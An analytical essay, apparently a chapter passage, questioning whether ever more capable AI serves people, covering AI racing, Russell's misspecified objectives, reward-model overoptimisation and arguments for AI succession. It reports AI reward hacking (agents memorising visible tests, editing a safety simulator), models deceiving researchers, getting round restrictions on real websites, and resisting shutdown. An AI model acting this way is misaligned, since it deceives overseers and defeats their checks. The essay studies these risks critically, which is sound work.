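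When AI companies compete, improving their products can also make results worse for users overall. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) found many settings where better data representations made predictions less accurate overall. Suppose three companies sell software that cannot tell certain customers apart, so each company must give them all the same answer. If 60% of these customers need answer X and 40% need Y, one company can attract enough customers by offering Y, and everyone can find a product that suits them. Better software then reduces the share of this group who need Y to 20%. Each company now gets more customers by offering X, so the 20% get the wrong answer from all three. This market is simplified, and software good enough to tell every customer apart would serve them all.

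### The gorilla problem

The question of whose utility counts is most serious when one party becomes far more intelligent than another. Campanella (2024) explains in *Which AI Risks Matter?* that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Human intelligence has been very useful to humans but has done little for gorillas, whose survival now depends on human decisions about their forests. Stuart Russell uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the risk that people could end up in the same position.

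Good's proof shows that each agent does better by its own standards when it reasons better, but it doesn't cover the effects on bystanders. It therefore gives gorillas no reason to welcome cleverer apes. Russell defines power within the standard model as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others, and people have this kind of power over gorillas.

Some critics argue that intelligence has too many dimensions for anything to be simply "smarter than humans". Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but this has not protected them from us. A machine would not have to beat us at everything to gain power over us.

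Brock (2026) makes a better objection in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. He argues that the comparison depicts helplessness without establishing which abilities would make people helpless, or how a machine would use those abilities to gain power over people who resist. He is right that an analogy with one pair of species cannot show this. People also choose what machines to build and what to connect them to, whereas gorillas had no influence over human evolution. But abilities that could give a machine power are easy to name, such as breaking into computers, which OpenAI's agents did to the company's own research systems.

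Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. In that case, people without access to the strongest machines would be in the gorillas' position.

### Why everyone may race

Fear of ending up in that position is itself a reason to build more capable AI. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If one races ahead while the other takes its time over safety, the racer gets 80 and the careful company 20. But each company that races causes accidents and public distrust that cost both companies 20:

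| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Whatever B does, A gets 10 more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 10 each, although each would have got 50 if neither had raced. States that fear falling behind in military AI could face a similar choice.

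The result depends on the cost of racing. Racing wins 30 from the rival, so a company that expected racing to cost it 40 would not race. If the cost were zero, both would race and still get 50 each, and their customers might get better products sooner. Much of the real disagreement is about how dangerous racing is, and better information could help with that. A company that wrongly puts the cost at 10 will race when it would be better off being careful. But if the cost is 20, both companies will race even if they are perfectly informed.

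"Our rivals will build it if we don't" can be a good reason for one company or country to build more capable AI. It doesn't support the maximisation claim, because someone can act on it and still wish that everyone would slow down. Franzen reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier of AI, while his company continued to compete on it. The table shows why these positions can be consistent.

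Greater intelligence does not automatically lead players to cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven AI agents played a game in which each could contribute tokens to a common pool that benefited the whole group. Each agent would get 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed, but each did best by keeping its own tokens while the others contributed. Llama 3.3, an ordinary language model, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while o1-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, contributed 5.4.

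The title is a little too sweeping. When another model, o3-mini, used more reasoning, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 12.6. But its payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0, probably in part because the agents punished one another more. It would have got more than 37.0 if nobody had contributed. All of these models are old, and the experiment is weak evidence of how current ones would play.

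In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents competing for a limited resource, such as charging points for cars. When there was room for fewer than about half of them, agents that used varied models and learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest agents did. When there was more room, they did better than the simplest agents. With room for only one, some agents in the most sophisticated group won 84% of the time while the system was overloaded 92% of the time. The comparison was not entirely fair, because Johnson set the simplest agents to try for a place at exactly the right average rate for the space available, whereas the others were not given the amount of space.

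Cooperation may be easier in small groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selfish strategies took over in every game when agents played in groups of 64, but groups of four had better results. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because only a handful of companies lead the field.

Changing the rules can also do more than improving the players. A fine of 15 for racing would make care the better choice for both companies in the table. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, gave teams of small AI models a puzzle whose 16 clues they had to combine. When the rules ensured that every clue reached the final decision-maker, the small models beat a model almost nine times as large by 58 percentage points. The advantage disappears when a stronger model can do for itself what the rules do. Han also stresses that penalties work only if someone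 can detect violations. An agreement to slow down AI would need inspectors who could tell whether a company was secretly training a new model.

### Gains from trade

Economists have a more hopeful answer to the gorilla problem, which is that weaker parties can gain by trading with stronger ones. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do 100 translations or write 20 lesson plans, while a teacher can do one translation or write two lesson plans. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five translations for each lesson plan it writes, while the teacher gives up only half a translation. The teacher therefore has a comparative advantage in lesson plans.

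If the teacher trades lesson plans to the machine's owner for two translations each, an hour's work gets the teacher four translations instead of one. The owner gets two lesson plans for 2.4 minutes of machine time instead of six. Both gain, and a trade like this exists whenever the two parties differ in how long one task takes them relative to the other.

People can also gain because they want different things. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so once they think further and realise this, they can strike a bargain instead of treating one's gain as the other's loss.

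However, comparative advantage does not guarantee the teacher a living. If anyone can rent the machine for $3 an hour and have it write two lesson plans for 30 cents, nobody will pay the teacher more than 30 cents for an hour of the same work. Mark Zuckerberg argues that human jobs will survive because computing power is finite, but this follows only if computing power also stays expensive. Farm horses kept a comparative advantage in some kinds of work after tractors arrived, but that work was often worth less than their feed. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines or vote to tax them, so they could still do well if they kept those rights.

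Trade also requires the stronger party to respect the weaker one's property. The theory shows that both sides can gain from trading, but the stronger side might gain even more by taking what it wants, as people did when they took land from gorillas for farming.

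## Greater intelligence in the service of the wrong objective

People choose the objectives of the machines they build. If they could state those objectives completely and correctly, premise 4 of the argument for maximisation, that the machine's intelligence will serve ends people have reason to want, would be much safer. Russell thinks they have very little chance of doing so in the real world. His criticism of the standard model has five steps:

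1. People give the machine a fixed objective, and it takes whatever actions best achieve that objective.
2. The objective leaves out some things that people care about.
3. The machine will give up any amount of those things for even a small gain in its objective.
4. A more intelligent machine can find more of these trades and carry them further.
5. Beyond some point, greater intelligence therefore makes the results worse for people.

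The argument doesn't apply to a game such as Go, because the rules define winning completely and a stronger program is better at what its designers wanted. Most real tasks have no such rules. Russell gives the example of social-media algorithms whose objective was to get clicks. People with predictable tastes are easier to please, so an algorithm can get more clicks by changing its users' preferences, and the designers had not specified that it shouldn't.

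Russell traces the mistake to a definition of intelligence that researchers borrowed from humans. People usually benefit from getting better at achieving objectives because the objectives are their own. But a machine's objectives are specified by someone else, so its success is good for people only to the extent that those objectives are the right ones. Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want, but his criticism could be correct even if this remedy failed.

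Russell argues that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. This could defeat the obvious safeguard of switching off a machine that misbehaves. The machine would not need a survival instinct, which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, says machines will lack unless people build one in. A car's route finder does not pose this problem because it searches only through roads. A system that can plan with computers, money and people has far more actions to choose from, and some of them would make it harder to switch off.

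### When optimisation helps and then harms

Suppose a hospital has 100 nurses to divide between surgery and aftercare. People value each service by the square root of the number of nurses working in it, so the first few nurses in either service matter most. The hospital's scheduling software has an objective that counts only the nurses in surgery. It starts with 20 in surgery and 80 in aftercare:

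| Nurses in surgery | Nurses in aftercare | Software's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 4.5 + 8.9 = 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 + 7.1 = 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 8.9 + 4.5 = 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

Suppose three programs have the same objective but differ in ability. A weak one that can find new shifts for only 30 nurses stops at the best possible division. A more capable one that can move 60 leaves people no better off than at the start, and one that can move all 80 leaves them much worse off. The first nurse to move adds about 0.05 to the value for people and the last subtracts 0.95, but the software's score rises by 1 for each move.

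The harm comes from leaving aftercare out altogether. If the software instead valued each service by the square root of its number of nurses, but gave aftercare only 80% of its proper weight, it would put about 61 nurses in surgery and 39 in aftercare. The value to people would be 14.06, less than 1% below the best possible. So some wrong objectives are not dangerous, and a stronger optimiser would do little harm in pursuing them.

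Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out is certain to be costly. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited. A robot's objective mentions some of the attributes and omits at least one. The robot eventually pushes its score as high as it can go. They proved that the person will end up below any level of well-being we care to name, however low, under two conditions:

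- If the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall low enough. How low depends on the u we have chosen.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. It holds whenever the benefits and costs of the attributes are additive, each extra unit of an attribute costs at least some fixed amount, and the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

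The hospital does not meet the second condition, because it cannot have fewer than zero nurses in aftercare. The value to people therefore never drops below 10. Many real attributes also have a lowest level, but that level can still be disastrous, as it is when the attribute is the number of people alive.

Their theorem assumes that nobody ever corrects the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that a person who keeps updating the objective is sure to gain, at least for a while, if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. If the scheduling software moves 10 nurses a week, a manager who checks every week can stop it at 50 and 50. If it moves 80 in a week, the manager will find nobody left in aftercare at the first check. The same supervision therefore protects people less well as the machine gets faster.

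### How much an objective would have to contain

More alarmingly, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that when an objective rewards outcomes, rather than particular actions such as copying what a human did, the danger comes from the agent's competence. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes a simulated safety test. Most power cuts happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent could hardly get a change to the code accepted.

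A designer could add a rule against editing the simulator, but there might be millions of other loopholes. Marklund and colleagues therefore calculated how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain for a very capable agent to be safe. In their simplest case, each possible outcome has a small chance of being safe and a small chance of being achievable. If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, 1 in a million is achievable, and we want a safe result at least 90% of the time, the objective must contain at least 8.5 million bits of information about people's preferences.

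That is about a megabyte, roughly the text of a long novel. But Marklund and colleagues think describing one real outcome, such as everything the grid will do over many years, might take terabytes. They also think the designer would need to describe millions or billions of outcomes, in case the first choices were not achievable.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a machine can infer nothing from people's preferences about one outcome about their preferences for any other. Under this assumption, a machine that learned we dislike a blackout in one town could not infer that we would dislike one in the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes, but still assume that preferences about one group are no guide to preferences about another. Real preferences are much more regular, and language models learn many of the regularities from text, so the calculation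 probably exaggerates the difficulty.

They also proved that even an objective containing very little information can produce better results than acting blindly if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. If they are right, the maximisation claim is false for any machine with a fixed, outcome-based objective, because the best level of capability is somewhere in the middle. They note that this may not describe today's systems, which developers usually train for a limited time and then stop changing.

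### Over-optimised reward models

Researchers can observe the same rise and fall in language models. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a proxy for the true objective. Asking people to judge the outputs would have cost too much, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the true objective. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised language models against these proxies. The score from the large reward model first rose and then fell, while the score from the proxy kept rising.

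The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one the proxy likes best. For this method, the true score followed the formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and equals √(log n − (n − 1)/n). The number α says how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's mistakes catch up. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β:

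| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers takes 60 times as much computation as choosing from 1,000 and gives a worse result. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but it followed a different formula. A larger reward model or more preference data reduced the problem.

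Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but recent work has found much the same pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the square of d, the improvement in the true score is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

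Once K passes log M, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. To double the useful amount of optimisation, a developer must therefore square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to 1 million. The best achievable improvement then grows by only about 41%, because it rises with the square root of that amount of optimisation. The formula closely fitted the experimental results. If it holds more widely, developers will need enormous increases in feedback to make use of ever stronger optimisers.

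Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that using a more accurate judge can train a worse model. They trained language models to write stories, using other models as judges. Some judges reasoned before choosing between two stories, and others answered immediately. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test, but in seven of eight comparisons the writers reached a higher peak rating with judges that answered immediately. In one case, a writer trained with a reasoning judge rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the writer trained with the matching immediate judge reached 961.

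The fixed test used stories by people, whereas the judge used in training had to assess stories the writer produced to get a high rating from it. Larger judges did generally help, so the results don't show that less capable judges are better. The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and a smaller follow-up with a different final assessor was inconclusive. The final assessor was an AI model that agreed with readers' votes on 79% of the human stories it had not seen before, so its mistakes could explain part of the apparent fall in quality.

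### Whether more capable models do worse

These experiments mostly varied how hard a model was optimised rather than how capable it was to begin with. Gao and colleagues compared a language model with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. The true scores of both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between the proxy's score and the true score was nearly identical, although the researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster. The larger model gained less from the training, but it began with better answers.

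Several newer studies suggest that more capable models exploit their objectives less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a program for reading data files to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. For a database, one visible test might sort records and another might combine two tables, while a hidden test would do both at once. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but even the strongest scored lower on them than on the visible ones.

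The gap also grew with the size of the task. It was at most 21 percentage points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000, which means a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent that had to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

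Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy without doing what people intended. This is probably too broad. The memorised answers are a clear case, but a program whose features don't work together may just be badly built. If so, much of the stronger models' advantage would come from better engineering, and we would learn less from it about their objectives. People also give stronger models larger tasks, so the gap users see in practice could stay the same or grow as models improve.

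*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar trend in models that answer questions about images. With a well-designed reward, the rate of reward hacking fell from 25.5% in a model with 2 billion parameters to 11.9% in one with 32 billion. With ambiguous questions, the largest model's rate was 15.8%. A cruder reward remained unreliable at every size. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that training on a visible reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve the agents' scores on a hidden measure of safety and sometimes lowered them.

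Russell's argument also assumes that a capable machine will pursue the wrong objective consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail this way in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving them the same questions many times. They divided the errors into bias, the same mistake every time, and variance, or inconsistency. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high has bias, while one that is sometimes 200 grams too high and sometimes 200 too low has variance.

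The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the result for the hardest questions was noisy. Variance can account for a larger share of the error even as total error falls. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 4 to 0.5 and its variance from 1 to 0.5, the share due to variance rises from 20% to 50% while the total error drops from 5 to 1.

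Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This is some reassurance against Russell's worst case, but the models they tested are old, and nearly all the tasks had well-defined right answers. They accept that in the case Russell is worried about, where developers specify the wrong objective, greater capability could remove the other errors and leave the wrong objective as the main error.

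### Two incidents in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at completing tasks without human help. During testing, however, it tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

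In this case the more capable model behaved worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that smarter models automatically serve people better. But this is only one comparison, and the two models presumably differed in training as well as ability. Testing also allowed OpenAI to notice the problem before customers did.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had found a way round a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal, but cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. A more capable agent will be better at finding ways round obstacles, which is useful when the obstacle is a software bug but harmful when it is a rule. We cannot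 say how common such failures are, or whether they increase with capability, without knowing how many tasks Claude completed properly over the same period.

### Knowing and caring

Russell argues that a machine might understand perfectly well the problems it is causing people, but that understanding them gives it no reason to stop if they do not count in its objective. He is responding to a common doubt that a very intelligent machine could make such a stupid mistake about what we want. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, argues that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it without understanding the problems it was causing them.

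The hospital software could predict exactly how many patients would suffer without aftercare and still get its highest score by assigning every nurse to surgery. A con artist also needs to know what people want and fear, but uses that knowledge against them. We would expect a more intelligent machine to be better at knowing what people want, but whether it cares, in the sense that what they want affects which action it chooses, depends on its objective.

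A better understanding of the user does still improve the results if the machine's objective is to do what the user meant. Developers now try to train language models in roughly this way, and the models take instructions in ordinary language instead of a formula. But the training still relies on reward models, tests and human ratings. A model could learn to do what gets a good rating instead of what people mean, and the two differ whenever the rater is mistaken.

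Bostrom generalised the distinction as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Russell credits the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, and gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it start rejecting addresses divisible by 17. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning program will work with any reward signal, whether it counts paper clips or digits of pi.

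The thesis implies that an intelligent machine could have a harmful goal, not that it is likely to have one. Developers choose the training, and a model that learns from human writing may acquire human concerns along with human knowledge. But the possibility is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals. Someone who wants to increase intelligence without limit therefore needs another reason to expect good goals however intelligent machines become.

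### The objection from moral realism

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones, and become good as a result. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that moral requirements apply to every rational being, which would presumably include a rational machine.

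This conclusion requires that there are moral truths, that greater intelligence helps an agent find them, and that an agent that finds them is moved to act on them. Philosophers disagree about all three claims, but the third is the most problematic here. People often say sincerely that they ought to give more to charity and then don't. A moral realist can reply that these people are irrational or haven't fully grasped the truth, and that a perfect reasoner would act differently.

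Bostrom answered this objection in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Even if full rationality includes being moved by moral truths, a machine could lack that part of rationality and still be extremely good at planning, science and persuasion. We might not call it fully rational, but it would be just as dangerous. The realist would have to show that a machine cannot have great practical ability without also responding to moral reasons, and the history of very able, very cruel people is evidence against that.

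Even if the objection succeeded, it might not help us. A machine that discovered the moral truth might conclude that people should give up meat, most of their wealth, or their place as the dominant species. Premise 4 requires ends that people have reason to want. A convinced moral realist could say that we have reason to want whatever is right, but others would first want a say in the matter.

### Two senses of intelligence

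The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They think the usual case for catastrophic risk depends on two claims: that AI could become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the first claim is about general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. If "intelligence" means different things in the two claims, the conclusion does not follow.

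Müller and Cannon are right that "intelligence" must have one meaning throughout the argument. A being that could think about anything might well ask whether paper clips were worth making. But the argument seems to hold if both claims are about instrumental intelligence. To escape control, a machine would have to be good at things like planning, persuading people and breaking into computers, and it could do all of these without questioning its goals. Müller and Cannon accept that machines with only instrumental intelligence could do serious damage if people designed or used them badly.

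It is also unclear where reflection would lead. People usually revise a goal because of something else they care about, as when a smoker quits for the sake of their children. A machine that cared only about paper clips would have no other goal to consider, so even after long reflection it might conclude that it should make more of them. A machine with many goals, as one trained on human writing might have, could revise some in favour of others, but its conclusions would depend on which goals it started with.

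The case for maximisation rests on the same mistake if it is based on the idea that AI's results in mathematics and software are a sign that machines will also become wise, since that would need separate evidence.

### Following intentions in ordinary use

Today's models provide some of that evidence. An early language model might answer a question with more questions, because it had learned only to continue text. Current models usually interpret badly worded requests correctly, and the stronger agents in *SpecBench* were better at building what the specification required. Russell's criticism would plainly be false if it implied that every increase in capability makes a model less useful.

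The criticism implies only that results get worse beyond some point, and ordinary use may not have reached that point. The hospital's software helped patients until it had moved 30 nurses, and a manager who looked only at the results up to then would have bought a more powerful version. The answers to most everyday requests are also easy to check, so people can reject bad ones. This would be much harder if a model wrote more code than anyone could read, which is why Zhao and colleagues tested agents on such large programs.

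Ordinary users also see only the models that companies decide to release, and GPT-6.1 Astra never reached them. Experience with only the models that passed their tests is a fair guide to the products people can buy, but it will make capability and good behaviour look more closely linked than they are.

A lower failure rate might not mean less harm, because people may trust a more reliable model with work where failures do more damage. Suppose an older model fails at one task in 100 and each failure costs $100 to fix, so failures cost $1 per task on average. A newer model fails at only one task in 1,000, but people trust it with work where each failure costs $10,000. Failures then cost $10 per task on average. Trusting the newer model with this work may still be worthwhile if the work is valuable enough.

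A machine that followed its user's intentions perfectly could still fail to serve ends that people have reason to want. It would make a fraudster better at fraud, for example. The same failure is possible even when users aren't malicious. Russell worries that people might let machines run more and more of civilisation until people could no longer run it themselves, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Because effort is tiring, people might ask at each stage for machines a little more helpful than was good for them.

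## Whether intelligence is worth creating for its own sake

Russell thinks a civilisation has failed if people can no longer run it. Some AI researchers think such a civilisation could be a success, as long as the machines running it were more intelligent than we are. Andreessen defends maximising intelligence on the grounds that it benefits people, but these researchers' case does not depend on benefiting people now alive.

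The best known of them is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning. Sutton predicts succession, the passing of power and resources from humans to AI systems or to humans augmented with AI. He also thinks, for separate reasons, that people should welcome it.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton explained the prediction to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, in four steps:

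1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four, but they are open to doubt. Countries can agree on something without a world government. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals had affordable substitutes, though, and a country could lose far more by giving up superintelligence.

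The most intelligent people don't run the world today either, because money, votes and armies also bring power. Sutton is thinking of much larger differences in intelligence, like the one between people and gorillas. A machine could also have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. But the machine's owners might keep that power for themselves. This would be succession only in the sense that AI-augmented humans had taken over, and most people would not be among them.

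Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected at a 2023 conference that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is hard to accept, since people wiped out the dodo and the great auk. Even if it were true, it would not refute Sutton's fourth step, which is about power, since gorillas lost control of their future without dying out.

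Sutton calls succession inevitable, a strong word for a conclusion that depends on four claims all being true. If each claim were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, he would have to be about 99.75% sure of each claim. He was more cautious in his earlier slides for *Creating Human-level AI*, where he put the chance that people would ever build even human-level AI at about 90%.

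### Reasons to welcome succession

Even if succession were certain, that would not make it good. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody looks forward to that just because it is certain. There is also less reason to work for succession if it will happen anyway.

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to think positively about it. People have tried to understand themselves for thousands of years, and finding out how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also asks us to step back from being human and consider the history of the universe in four great stages: dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things.

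Sutton calls plants, animals and people replicators. Parents, for example, can make a child without understanding how its intelligence works. Designers who understood intelligence could change it faster and in more ways, and the machines they designed could design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud to begin this stage of designed intelligence, and in the abstract for his talk *The future of AI* he recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

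Today's AI may not belong to an age of design. Developers train a language model without understanding most of what it learns, which makes them rather like parents. Sutton thinks language models are a dead end, but his plan in the slides was to design only general principles and let computation and data determine the rest, so much of the resulting mind would be undesigned too.

A later stage is not necessarily better than an earlier one. Cosmologists expect the stars to burn out eventually, and the darkness that follows won't be an improvement just because it comes later.

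Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, has a similar problem. Its manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, describes a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations and proposes to follow this "will of the universe". But a tendency in nature doesn't show that we should follow it, any more than water's tendency to run downhill shows that we shouldn't build dams.

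Sutton and the accelerationists both need a further premise about value: a world run by more intelligent successors would be better than one run by people, even if people gained nothing from it. People have defended at least four claims that might support it:

| Claim | Who has defended it, or something close to it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence has intrinsic value | Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism |
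| The new minds would have valuable experiences | The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom |
| Favouring humans is an unjustified bias | Larry Page, co-founder of Google |
| The successors would be our descendants | The roboticist Hans Moravec |

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, combines the first two. In the notes to his podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, he asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes this as an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. Faggella thinks such a successor should be conscious as well as immensely capable.

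### A vast intelligence that feels nothing

Verdon wrote that if one wants more intelligence in the universe, staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" is counter-productive. This may be true, but it isn't a reason to want more intelligence.

The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that we can test whether something has intrinsic value by imagining that it exists alone. We can apply this test to intelligence by imagining a machine the size of a galaxy that could outthink every human who has ever lived. It feels nothing, and its only goal is to keep a steel ball perfectly polished. It is extremely intelligent in the usual sense, because it could achieve its goal in almost any circumstances. If intelligence has intrinsic value, a universe that contains only this machine and its ball is much better, in one respect, than an empty one.

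Most people would probably say that the machine's intelligence makes the universe no better. Someone could insist that it does, and nobody could prove them wrong, but they would also have to say that doubling the machine's intelligence would improve the universe again, even though the ball was already perfectly polished. We should be a little careful with such cases, because it is hard to imagine a mind like this without picturing either a person or an ordinary machine.

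A more technical problem is that the ranking of two agents on Legg and Hutter's measure can depend on the choice of programming language. If intelligence in that sense had intrinsic value, that choice could determine which of two minds was worth more. Valuing complexity instead doesn't help. A string of random digits has about the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible for its length, so by that standard a universe full of random noise would be better than one with people in it.

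### Knowledge and achievement

The best philosophical support for creating intelligence for its own sake comes from perfectionism, the view that developing valuable capacities is good in itself, whether or not anyone enjoys it. Aristotle thought that a good human life consists largely in using reason well. Thomas Hurka, in his 1993 book *Perfectionism*, counted knowledge and the successful pursuit of far-reaching plans among the things that make a life good. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that if two worlds had equal virtue and pleasure, the one whose people understood far more about the laws of nature would be better.

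If Ross is right that happiness is not the only thing that matters, a machine that understood far more than we do might have something of value, but the value would lie in its understanding rather than its intelligence. A brilliant person who slept through life would still be intelligent but would achieve nothing. A perfectionist can also say that the galaxy-sized machine achieves very little, because polishing a ball is trivial however cleverly it is done.

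Suppose the machine stops polishing and works out all of physics, still without feeling anything. Perfectionists could disagree about whether it knows physics or merely stores the answers, as a library does. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises the same question on a smaller scale. Mathematicians can value the proof without deciding whether the AI achieved anything in the sense that makes a life go well.

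Many perfectionists also judge a being by how well it develops its own nature. A child who learns to read has developed a human capacity, and it would be odd to replace the child with someone who can already read. This kind of perfectionism supports educating people more strongly than it supports replacing them with more intelligent machines.

Consciousness seems to make the biggest difference in these cases, though it may not be enough by itself. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists consciousness, separate individuals, art, science, philosophy and curiosity among the things he would want from a successor. He points out that even a machine that only wanted paper clips would study physics to build better paper-clip machines, but it might have no use for music.

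Accelerationists tend to treat intelligence and consciousness as the same thing. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by a supporter, quotes their manifesto's claim that the light of "consciousness/intelligence" must move to non-biological materials to spread to the stars. But machines might spread one without the other. Some accelerationists reply that unconscious machines would lose to conscious ones in evolutionary competition. However, nobody knows whether consciousness would help a machine compete, and if it used energy without improving performance, the unconscious machines would win.

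### A happy community of modest ability

For total utilitarians, who care only about the sum of well-being, the polishing machine has no value if it feels nothing. Their reason for welcoming succession is that machines might one day feel much more than we do.

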